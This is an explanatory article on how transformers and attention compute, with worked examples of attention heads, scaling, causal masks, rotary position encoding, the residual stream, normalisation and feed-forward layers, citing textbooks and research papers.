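# Computational explanations of transformers and attention

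## What a transformer is and what it means to explain one

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and computes a result at each position that can depend on other positions. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, and it now forms the core of essentially all large language models (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). Its characteristic operation, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, attention computes a weighted average of information from the positions available to that position, with weights that depend on the sequence itself.

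*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. Given "So long and thanks for", the book's example model assigns a probability of .44 to "all", .33 to "the", .15 to "your" and .08 to "that". A program then picks a word at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A chatbot produces its answer with the same loop, by continuing a text that begins with the user's question.

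### Tokens, vectors, weights and softmax

Strictly, the units are tokens rather than words. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Common English words are usually one token each, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin show a 12-word German sentence that becomes 27 tokens. The vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, typically has tens of thousands of entries, each with an index number. These numbers are only labels, so tokens 5,001 and 5,002 need not be similar. The network therefore begins by replacing each index with an embedding, a vector that represents the token.

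A vector is a list of numbers. The easiest ones to read are counts, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, use counts of how often a word occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. That gives (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". To measure how well two vectors match, multiply the entries that stand in the same place and add up the products. The result is the dot product:

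$$v \cdot w = v_1w_1 + v_2w_2 + \dots + v_Nw_N$$

The dot product is 40,716 for "cherry" and "information" and about 12.3 million for "digital" and "information". It is high when two vectors have large values in the same places. It also grows with the size of the numbers, so frequent words score high against almost everything. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors corrects for this and gives 0.018 for the first pair and 0.996 for the second. The vectors inside a transformer are harder to interpret than these because their entries can be negative and have no labels such as "times seen near pie". The dot product works the same way on them, and attention uses it to score how well one position matches another.

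A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each number in the new vector is the dot product of the old vector with one row of the matrix. For example, a matrix with the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, ½) turns the three counts for "cherry" into (442, 5) and those for "digital" into (5, 1676.5). The two new numbers are in effect a food score and a computing score. A person chose the rows in this example, but training sets the numbers in a transformer's matrices, which are called weights. The weights and some added constants, called biases, make up the network's parameters. Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them.

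One more operation, softmax, turns a list of scores into proportions. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

$$\text{softmax}(u)_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

*Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives the scores behind the example above: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61. Dividing each by their sum, about 7.49, gives .44, .33, .15 and .08. The proportions are always positive, even for negative scores, and sum to 1. They depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to all four would not change them. Transformers use softmax inside attention, where the proportions set how much each position contributes to the average, and again at the end, where they are the probabilities of each possible next token.

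### How training sets the weights

Jurafsky and Martin explain pretraining through Claude Shannon's guessing game, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and learns the right answer after every miss. In pretraining, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position of a real text. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If the next token is "all", a network that gave it a probability of .44 has a loss of 0.82, and one that gave it .08 has a loss of 2.53. The program then uses gradient descent, which means it works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answers, so developers can train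 on enormous amounts of it. Llama 3.1 405B was pretrained on over 15 trillion tokens.

The loss contains no term for grammar, arithmetic or facts, but learning any of them can lower it. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", where a network that has learned the fact will predict the next word better than one that has not.

A network that has only been pretrained continues text and may not do what a user asks. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training adjusts the weights further. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses ranked by people or other models. They then reward it for correct results on tasks with checkable answers, such as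 mathematics problems. The weights stay fixed when people use the finished model.

### From recurrent networks to the transformer

Before 2017, the usual network for text was recurrent. It processed words one at a time, and after each word it computed a new hidden state, a single vector, from that word and the previous state. A translation system joined two such networks. An encoder compressed the source sentence into one vector, which was the same size whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector.

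Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that this fixed-size vector was a bottleneck. Their encoder kept a separate vector $h_j$ for every source word. Before the decoder produced its *i*-th word, a small network scored each of these vectors against the decoder's current state, softmax turned the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and the decoder received the weighted sum

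$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" described this weighting of the source words as a mechanism of attention. The weights change with every output word, so the decoder can draw on a different part of the source each time. When translating "European Economic Area" into French, which reverses the word order, the model skipped the first two words and put its weight for "zone" on "Area".

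They tested the idea on English-to-French translation and measured quality in BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the system with attention scored 26.75 and the one without scored 17.82. Even an attention system trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50. The system without attention got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the attention system trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline at 50 words or more. One long test sentence ended by saying that a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The system without attention translated the beginning well but then departed from the meaning, basing the decision on "son état de santé", his state of health.

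Attention may not account for all of the gain, because the attention system's encoder also processed the sentence in both directions, with an extra 1,000 units for the backward pass. Still, the trouble with long sentences is what one would expect if the fixed-size vector was the bottleneck.

Bahdanau and colleagues had added attention to a recurrent network, and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent network to make computation faster. A recurrent network cannot compute its state at the hundredth word until it has computed its state at the ninety-ninth, so it cannot make full use of hardware that can do thousands of operations at once, and the problem gets worse as the text gets longer. In a transformer, attention also operates within a single sentence (self-attention), and during training a layer can process all positions at the same time.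 Information has a shorter path too, because self-attention connects the first and last words directly, whereas in a recurrent layer information from the first word must be preserved through every intermediate update to reach the last.

Self-attention compares every position with every other, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. For the sentences models handled in 2017, it still took less computation than recurrence. By the formulas in Vaswani and colleagues' paper, which leave out constant factors, a layer with vectors of 512 numbers needs about 1.3 million operations for a 50-token sentence if it uses self-attention, and about 13 million if it is recurrent. For texts much longer than 512 tokens, recurrence needs fewer operations. The paper's larger model scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier systems, after three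 and a half days of training on eight graphics processors.

The 2017 transformer had an encoder and a decoder. Every position in the encoder can draw on every other, while a mask in the decoder blocks later positions so that the prediction of a token cannot depend on that token or anything after it. Many later models keep only one of the two parts. *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, lists the BERT family as encoders, GPT, Claude and Llama as decoders, and Flan-T5 and the speech recogniser Whisper as models with both parts. An encoder suits classifying text that is already complete. A decoder produces new text, which is why, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, language models have shifted towards decoders. From here on, "transformer" means a decoder.

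### What is left to explain

A page or two of equations can specify a transformer's design exactly, including the number of layers, the size of each matrix, and the order of operations. The equations don't determine what a trained model does. Vaswani and colleagues trained transformers with the same kind of architecture to do two different tasks, translating and parsing English sentences into their grammatical parts. The models behaved differently because gradient descent had set their weights differently.

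Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models*, similarly write that the training objective is well understood because people define it explicitly, but the algorithms and representations inside the model "are not pre-defined" and come out of training. Companies also keep the weights of many leading models private, but publishing them would not by itself reveal those algorithms. Anyone with the weights can follow the billions of arithmetic steps that lead from "So long and thanks for" to "all" and still not know whether the model retrieved the title of a Douglas Adams novel or relied on some general pattern about how people give thanks.

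Which of these counts as the explanation depends on the question, and two older sets of distinctions help separate the questions. One comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. His computational level concerns what problem a system solves and why it solves that one. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes from one to the other. The implementation level concerns how physical parts carry out those steps. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, repeat his example of an adding machine. The computational level describes the machine as adding numbers, the algorithmic level specifies whether it uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals, and the implementation level specifies whether it is made of gears or transistors.

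In *Representing Visual Information*, Marr drew the same distinction in mathematics. The theory of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, holds however the transform is calculated. But in *Vision*, Marr (1982) asked whether the levels were really independent and answered "Not really", because the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the hardware that has to run it. Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models, placing next-token prediction at the computational level, the model's representations and procedures at the algorithmic level, and its artificial neurons and their connections at the implementation level. They therefore use "implementation" to mean the network's weights and units, not the physical hardware.

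The other set comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances for predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance toward a chess computer predicts its next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the circuits and predicts the move from the program alone, assuming that the machine will do what its makers built it to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, and predicts that it will make the best move available.

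## How one attention head computes its output

An attention head takes one vector for each position in the text and returns one new vector for each position. The input vectors are the token embeddings in the first layer, and the embeddings as transformed by earlier layers in every layer after that.

### Queries, keys and values

Let $x_i$ be the vector at position *i*. The head multiplies it by three matrices and gets three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value:

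$$q_i = W^Q x_i \qquad k_i = W^K x_i \qquad v_i = W^V x_i$$

A position's query helps determine which positions it draws on. Its key helps determine how much other positions draw on it, and its value is what they receive when they do. An attention head matches a query to every key to some degree and returns a blend of all the values. The names suggest a database lookup, which instead returns only the value stored under the one matching key.

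In the 2017 transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, $x_i$ has 512 entries, and each query, key and value has 64. Each of the three matrices therefore has 64 rows and 512 columns, or 32,768 trained numbers.

The remaining steps, in the per-position form that Kolaitis and Sengupta give, are these:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}(s_i)_j \qquad y_i = W^O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

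The head takes the dot product of position *i*'s query with the key of every position that *i* can attend to, including its own. It divides each dot product by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, to get a score. Softmax turns the scores for position *i* into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and the head uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values. An output matrix $W^O$ then maps this shorter vector back to full length, which is 512 entries in the 2017 model.

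Programs do this for all positions at once, which is why the usual formula has matrices in it:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each row of *Q* is the query for one position, and the rows of *K* and *V* are the corresponding keys and values. The superscript *T* means that the rows of *K* become columns, so $QK^T$ is a square table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product of query *i* with key *j*. Softmax works on each row separately, and multiplying by *V* gives the weighted average of the values for each row. The formula omits the output matrix, which is applied afterwards.

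### A worked example

As an example, we can compute the head's output at the third token of a three-token text. The vectors $x_i$ have three entries, and the queries, keys and values have two. If the third position's vector is (0, 0, 1) and the rows of the key matrix are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), that position's key is (2, 1). The other queries, keys and values are computed the same way. The third position's query is (2, 0), and the keys and values are in the table.

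| Position | Key | Value | Raw score | Scaled score | Exponential | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.187 | (0.187, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.045 | (0, 0.045) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.768 | (0.768, 0.768) |

The raw score for the first position is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. The query's second entry is zero, so only the first entry of each key affects the score, and the raw scores for the second and third positions are 0 and 4. The keys have two entries, so the scaled scores are the raw scores divided by √2, about 1.41. The exponentials of the scaled scores add up to 22.03, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. Adding the last column gives the weighted average, (0.955, 0.813).

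In the last step, the head multiplies the weighted sum of its value vectors by the output matrix. If the matrix's rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's output at the third position is (0.955, 0.813, 1.768).

Most of this average comes from the third position's own value, since a position can attend to itself and often does. The second position still contributes a little despite its score of zero, because softmax gives every finite score a positive weight.

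### Why the scores are divided by the square root of the key length

Without the division, the exponentials in the example would be 7.39, 1 and 54.60. The weights would be 0.117, 0.016 and 0.867, and the average would be (0.984, 0.883). The largest score has a larger weight than it does with the division, but the difference is modest because the keys have only two entries.

The typical size of a raw score, the dot product of a query and a key, grows with the length of the keys. Vaswani and colleagues explain why in a footnote. Suppose the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product of two entries then also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the dot product, a sum of $d_k$ such products, has variance $d_k$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{d_k}$. For keys with 64 entries, the standard deviation is 8, so a difference of 8 between two tokens' raw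 scores would be ordinary. Softmax would then give the higher-scoring token $e^8$, or about 2,981, times the weight of the other. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces the difference to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7.

Such lopsided weights make the head hard to train because they barely respond to the small changes that gradient descent makes. With only two tokens, a weight $\alpha$ responds to a small change in its scaled score at the rate $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. This rate is 0.197 when the scores differ by 1 and 0.0003 when they differ by 8, which is nearly 600 times smaller. Dividing by 8 also makes each score an eighth as sensitive to the query and key, so scaling makes the weight about 70 times more sensitive to them overall.

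Vaswani and colleagues only suspected this explanation was correct. Their evidence was an earlier comparison of dot-product attention with additive attention, which uses a small network to compute the scores, as in Bahdanau's translation system. The two methods did about equally well with short keys, but unscaled dot products did worse with long ones. This result fits the explanation but doesn't test it directly.

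The calculation also assumes that the entries have variance 1, but training changes the matrices and can change that variance. Many recent models therefore normalise each query and key before taking the dot product. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual method, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies learned scaling factors. Without those factors, a normalised vector of 64 entries has length 8, so no scaled score can exceed 8 × 8 / 8 = 8. The same report cites a 2025 finding that normalisation kept the largest scores within a stable range through a full training run. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a research model from November 2026 that still normalises queries and keys.

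### The causal mask

To apply the decoder's mask, the head replaces the score of every later position with −∞ before softmax. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, those positions get zero weight, and the remaining weights still sum to 1.

Suppose the second position in the example also had the query (2, 0). The mask removes the third token before softmax, which leaves scaled scores of 1.41 and 0, weights of 0.804 and 0.196, and a weighted average of (0.804, 0.196). Deleting the third weight after softmax would leave weights of 0.187 and 0.045, which add up to 0.232 instead of 1. The first position can attend only to itself, so for any query its weight is 1 and its average is its own value, (1, 0).

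The mask matters most in training, when the whole text is already available. Without it, a head at the second position could copy information from the third token, which is the one the network is supposed to predict. The loss would fall, but the network would be useless for writing new text, where the next token does not exist yet.

### Fixed matrices and changing weights

The word "weights" has two meanings here. The entries of $W^Q$, $W^K$, $W^V$ and $W^O$ are trained parameters. They are the same at every position, so a longer text requires no extra parameters. The head computes the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ anew for each text.

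If we replace the second token in the example with one whose key is (3, 0), the second raw score rises from 0 to 6, and the weights change from (0.187, 0.045, 0.768) to (0.045, 0.768, 0.187). The first token loses three-quarters of its weight because the second token now matches the query better, even though the first token's key, the query and all the matrices are unchanged.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rearranged the formulas to separate two parts of this computation. The score before scaling depends on the query and key matrices only through their product:

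$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^T (W^Q)^T W^K x_j$$

Position *j* contributes $\alpha_{ij} W^O W^V x_j$ to the head's output at position *i*. The first two matrices set the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, which determines where information comes from. The other two, $W^V$ and $W^O$, determine what information moves and in what form. If training changed only $W^V$ and $W^O$, the head could keep the same attention pattern but move entirely different information.

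The rearrangement also shows that the separate names "query" and "key" explain little, because very different query and key matrices with the same product give the same scores. Programs keep the matrices separate because it saves work. In the 2017 model, $W^O W^V$ would be a 512-by-512 matrix with 262,144 entries, while the two separate matrices have 65,536 in total. The small size also limits the head, because everything it moves from one position to another must pass through a vector of 64 numbers.

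In their course notes *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) point out that everything in a head apart from softmax is linear. With the attention weights held fixed, doubling every incoming vector would double the output. The head's ability to treat the same token differently in different texts comes from the attention weights.

### Several heads at once

One head computes one weighted average per position, and averages lose information. If a head puts half its weight on a token with value (1, 0) and half on a token with value (0, 1), the result is (0.5, 0.5). Putting all its weight on a single token with value (0.5, 0.5) would give the same result, so later layers could not distinguish the two cases.

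Transformers therefore run several heads side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices. One head can then put its weight on the preceding word while another puts its weight on the subject of the sentence. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with keys of 64 entries instead of one head with keys of 512, so total computation was about the same.

Their paper describes the combination as joining the heads' averages end to end into one long vector and multiplying that by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results. If $r^1$ and $r^2$ are the averages from two heads, and the large matrix consists of two blocks side by side, then

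$$\begin{bmatrix} W^{O}_1 & W^{O}_2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \end{bmatrix} = W^{O}_1 r^1 + W^{O}_2 r^2$$

Joining them is faster on a computer because one large multiplication replaces several small ones. The sum is more useful for explanation because it shows that each head in a layer works independently and makes a separate contribution, which researchers can measure or remove. Heads in different layers are not independent in this way, because a later head works on vectors that earlier heads have changed.

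### Word order

Nothing so far depends on how far apart two tokens are. The score $q_i \cdot k_j$ is computed from the contents of two vectors, and *i* and *j* only identify which vectors to use. A token one place back and an identical token a thousand places back would get the same score.

Li (2026) states in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that, for attention without a mask, shuffling the input vectors shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. A causal mask adds some information about order, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. But the mask does not help a head in the first layer distinguish "dog bites man." from "man bites dog." at the full stop, because the head attends to the same four tokens in both cases and a weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

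The mask can also give later layers information about position. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over all visible positions, and the value is 1 at a marker that opens the text and 0 everywhere else. The head's output is then 1/2 at the second position, 1/3 at the third and 1/100 at the hundredth, so later layers could in principle work out the position from it. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, doubt that this is enough in practice. They proved that, because tokens can repeat, a head with no position encoding cannot reliably put nearly all its weight on the preceding token. For example, if the incoming vectors for "no no no" are identical, so are their keys, and at the third "no" the head gives each position a weight of one third.

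The 2017 transformer represented token order by adding a position vector to each embedding. The position vector's entries were sines and cosines of the position, with wavelengths from about 6 tokens to about 63,000. Vaswani and colleagues also tried learning a vector for each position and got nearly identical results. GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a table of learned vectors, so they had no vector for positions beyond the end of the table.

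### Rotary position encoding

Most open language models now use rotary position embedding, which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced. This method rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, just before the head takes the dot product. It adds nothing to the token embeddings.

This is easiest to see in two dimensions. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The query (2, 0) and the key (1, 0) point the same way, so their dot product is 2. Suppose each is then rotated by 30° per position. A query at position 5 turns by 150° to (−1.73, 1), and a key at position 3 turns by 90° to (0, 1). The angle between them is now 60°, so their dot product is 2 × 1 × cos 60° = 1. If both tokens move ten places later, the query becomes (0, 2) and the key becomes (0.87, 0.5). Both vectors have turned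 by the same extra amount, so the angle between them is still 60° and the dot product is still 1.

In general, let $\theta$ be the angle per position and $R(\phi)$ the matrix that rotates a vector by $\phi$:

$$R(\phi) = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\phi & -\sin\phi \\ \sin\phi & \cos\phi \end{bmatrix}$$

For a query at position *m* and a key at position *n*,

$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big) \cdot \big(R(n\theta)\,k\big) = q \cdot R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k$$

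The two positions appear on the right-hand side only as the difference $n-m$. Each vector's rotation depends on its absolute position, but the score depends on the contents of the two vectors and the difference between their positions. The values usually aren't rotated, so position affects the weight a head gives each value but not the value itself.

Real models split the query and key into pairs of entries, rotate each pair at its own speed, and sum over all pairs to get the score. If every pair turned by 30° per position, the angle would come full circle after 12 positions, and a token 12 places back would get the same score as one at distance zero. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57°) per token and comes full circle in just over 6 tokens. The slowest turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token and takes about 63,000 tokens.

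EleutherAI's 2021 post *rotary embeddings* compared rotation with older methods. In models of about 1.4 billion parameters, the loss on held-out text was 2.240 with learned position vectors, 2.223 when the head added to each score a learned number that depended on the range of distances, and 2.173 with rotation. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) and many other descriptions of recent models still list some form of rotary encoding.

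Researchers are less sure why it works so well. Su and colleagues listed as an advantage that the link between tokens weakens with distance. Barbero and colleagues showed that this need not happen. They proved that for any query and any distance, some key gets its highest score at exactly that distance. And if the entries of queries and keys are random draws from a normal distribution, the average score is zero at every distance. The link does weaken with distance under special conditions, such as when all the entries of the query and key are equal.

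The two-dimensional example shows how a head can favour a particular distance. If the key stays at (1, 0) for every token but the original query is turned back by 30°, to (1.73, −1), the rotations line the query up with a key one position earlier, giving a score of 2. The score is 1.73 for a key at the same position or two positions back. Longer vectors widen the gap, and softmax then gives nearly all the weight to the preceding token, whatever it is.

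Barbero and colleagues found heads of this kind in Gemma 7B, an open Google model with 16 heads in each layer. One head in the first layer puts its weight on the preceding token and relies mainly on the fastest-turning pairs. Another puts its weight on the current token, and the researchers could not explain why. Most heads rely mainly on the slowest pairs, which barely turn across a few hundred tokens. The researchers suggest that these pairs match tokens by content, because distance hardly changes their scores.

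If so, a model should perform almost as well when the slowest pairs don't rotate at all. To test this, they trained versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On one dataset, perplexity was 4.86 with no position encoding, 4.46 with all pairs rotating, and 4.44 with the slowest quarter not rotating. With only the fastest quarter rotating, it was 4.53. The gain from 4.46 to 4.44 is too small to be strong evidence of an improvement, but the result suggests that the slowest rotations are unnecessary at this scale. The texts were at most about 8,000 tokens long, and the team lacked the resources to test longer ones.

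Some newer models take the same idea further. Gemma 4 rotates every pair in layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens, but only a quarter of the pairs in layers that attend to the whole text. Arcee's Trinity models use no position encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text. Both designs fit the view that exact distance matters mostly between nearby tokens, though Gemma's was also meant to save memory. None of these methods guarantees that a model will handle very long texts well. A program can compute a rotation for position one million, but, as Li points out, that does not make a model reliable at lengths it was not trained on.

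### What the word "attention" means here

Vaswani and colleagues define attention as a function that takes a query and a set of keys and values and returns a weighted sum of the values. Awareness is not part of the definition, and a spreadsheet could compute the worked example above. Whether a system that uses this operation is aware of anything is a separate question, and the name "attention" is not evidence either way.

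Attention in a transformer also lacks the effort and single focus that the word suggests in people. A head performs the same number of operations whether it spreads its weight evenly or puts nearly all of it on one token. The decoder of the 2017 base model has six layers with eight self-attention heads each, so it computes 48 separate sets of these weights for every position. The only real resemblance to human attention is competition, since the weights sum to 1 and more for one token means less for the others.

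Researchers say that a head "attends to" a token when the token's attention weight is large. A token with a large weight can still contribute little if its value is close to zero, so the weight alone does not show that the token mattered to the output. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the preceding token if it is an apostrophe, as at the "m" in "I'm", and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. The weights have to sum to 1, so the head must give weight to some token even when there is no apostrophe.

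## The rest of the layer and the loop that produces text

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads followed by a feed-forward layer, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a change and adds it:

$$x' = x + \text{attention}(\text{norm}(x))$$
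$$x'' = x' + \text{feedforward}(\text{norm}(x'))$$

$x$ is one position's vector as it enters the layer, "attention" is the sum of the heads' outputs at that position, and "norm" rescales the vector first. The heads also use vectors from earlier positions, which this notation leaves out. The next layer starts from $x''$.

### The residual stream

In GPT-2, the first $x$ is the token's embedding plus a position vector. After twelve layers, $x$ is that starting vector plus 24 additions, two from each layer. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick finds the name misleading because a residue is normally what remains after something is removed, while each part of a layer produces an adjustment to add.

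In the earlier worked example, the third position's vector was (0, 0, 1) and the head's output was (0.955, 0.813, 1.768). If we leave out normalisation, the stream after that head is their sum, (0.955, 0.813, 2.768).

Researchers say that a component "writes" to the stream when it adds its output, and "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by one of its matrices. A late layer can read what an early one wrote because multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results. If the stream is an embedding $e$ plus the outputs $a$ and $f$ of two earlier components, then

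$$W(e + a + f) = We + Wa + Wf$$

A matrix in layer ten therefore acts directly on what a head in layer two added, without the layers in between having to pass it along. Elhage and colleagues multiply the earlier component's output matrix by the later component's input matrix to get a single matrix, called virtual weights, that describes the connection. If that product is zero, the later component does not respond to the earlier one's output.

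What a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. A head whose values have 64 entries can change the stream in only 64 independent directions, so two heads can avoid interfering by using different directions. But a large model has far more components than its stream has entries, so many must share directions.

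### What normalisation does

The stream tends to grow as layers add to it, and larger vectors give larger dot products. Normalisation keeps the input to each part of a layer at a steady scale. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. The entries of (2, 0, 4, 6) have mean 3 and standard deviation 2.24, so the result before the learned adjustments is (−0.45, −1.34, 0.45, 1.34). A vector ten times as large gives the same result. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction.

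The 2017 transformer normalised after each addition, which rescaled the running sum. The equations above normalise only the copy that enters each part, which *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) describes as the more widespread arrangement. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in models with 400 million parameters. The loss on held-out text was 7.46 with normalisation after the addition and 3.43 with normalisation before each part. Normalising both the input and the output of each part, as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 do, gave 3.34 and made the running sum grow more slowly.

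As the stream grows, each layer's share of it shrinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the developers of the Kimi models responded by replacing the plain sum with a weighted one. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), Kimi K3 uses softmax weights to combine at most nine vectors: the embedding, summaries of completed blocks of layers, and the sum so far within the current block. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps several streams in parallel and mixes them between layers. The two update equations do not hold exactly for either model.

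Even in GPT-2, normalisation keeps the contributions from being fully separate. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so removing one head's output changes the scale of everything else. Researchers often treat the divisor as fixed when they estimate a head's direct effect on the next token's score. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) that the average error of these estimates in GPT-2 small was about half the average size of the true effect.

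Baroni and colleagues also replaced the changing divisors in trained GPT-2 models with constants, one at a time, and trained the models a little more after each replacement. On a filtered set of texts, the final loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. Removing every divisor at once broke the models. A trained GPT-2 can therefore do nearly as well without normalisation, but it has to adapt gradually.

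### The feed-forward layer

A feed-forward layer first multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix to get a longer vector. It then applies a non-linear function *f* to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. GPT-2 small goes from 768 entries to 3,072 and back. The 3,072 intermediate units are the layer's neurons. Leaving out biases, the layer computes

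$$\text{feedforward}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ is the *i*-th row of the first matrix and $v_i$ is the *i*-th column of the second.

The simplest common choice for *f* is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a layer with two neurons receives the vector (0.955, 0.813, 2.768), again without normalisation. The first neuron has $k_1$ = (1, 1, −1), so its dot product with the vector is −1. ReLU sets this to zero, and the neuron adds nothing. The second has $k_2$ = (0, −1, 1), so its dot product is 1.955, which ReLU leaves unchanged. With $v_2$ = (1, 0, −1), the second neuron adds (1.955, 0, −1.955), and the stream becomes (2.910, 0.813, 0.813).

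Without *f*, the expansion would be pointless, because multiplying by two matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by their product. The function lets a neuron contribute to the output for some inputs and not others. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that newer models have replaced GELU with SwiGLU. SwiGLU adds a third matrix, so two dot products determine each neuron's activity instead of one.

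The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. But attention has already added information from earlier tokens to the stream, so the feed-forward layer at "bank" can respond differently after "river" than after "savings".

### Are feed-forward layers memories?

The formula resembles attention, since $k_i \cdot x$ measures a match and $v_i$ is what the match returns. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value, and proposes that each pair works as a memory, in which the key detects a pattern in the text and the value makes the tokens that tend to follow it more likely. Unlike in attention, the keys and values are trained weights that stay the same for every text, and the match strengths need not sum to 1.

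"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examines what activates 160 neurons in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each neuron, the researchers collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated it most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The lower layers tended to respond more to particular words and the upper layers more to topics.

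The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the matrix the model uses at the end to score tokens. They then checked whether the top-scoring token was the one that followed the text that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and they matched only 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. Chance would give about 0.0004%, so the link is real. One of the clearest cases was a value in layer 15 whose top token, "part", came next in 46 of the neuron's 50 strongest examples, such as one ending "owing in large".

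A single memory usually doesn't determine a layer's output. Between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active on a typical text, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any individual value.

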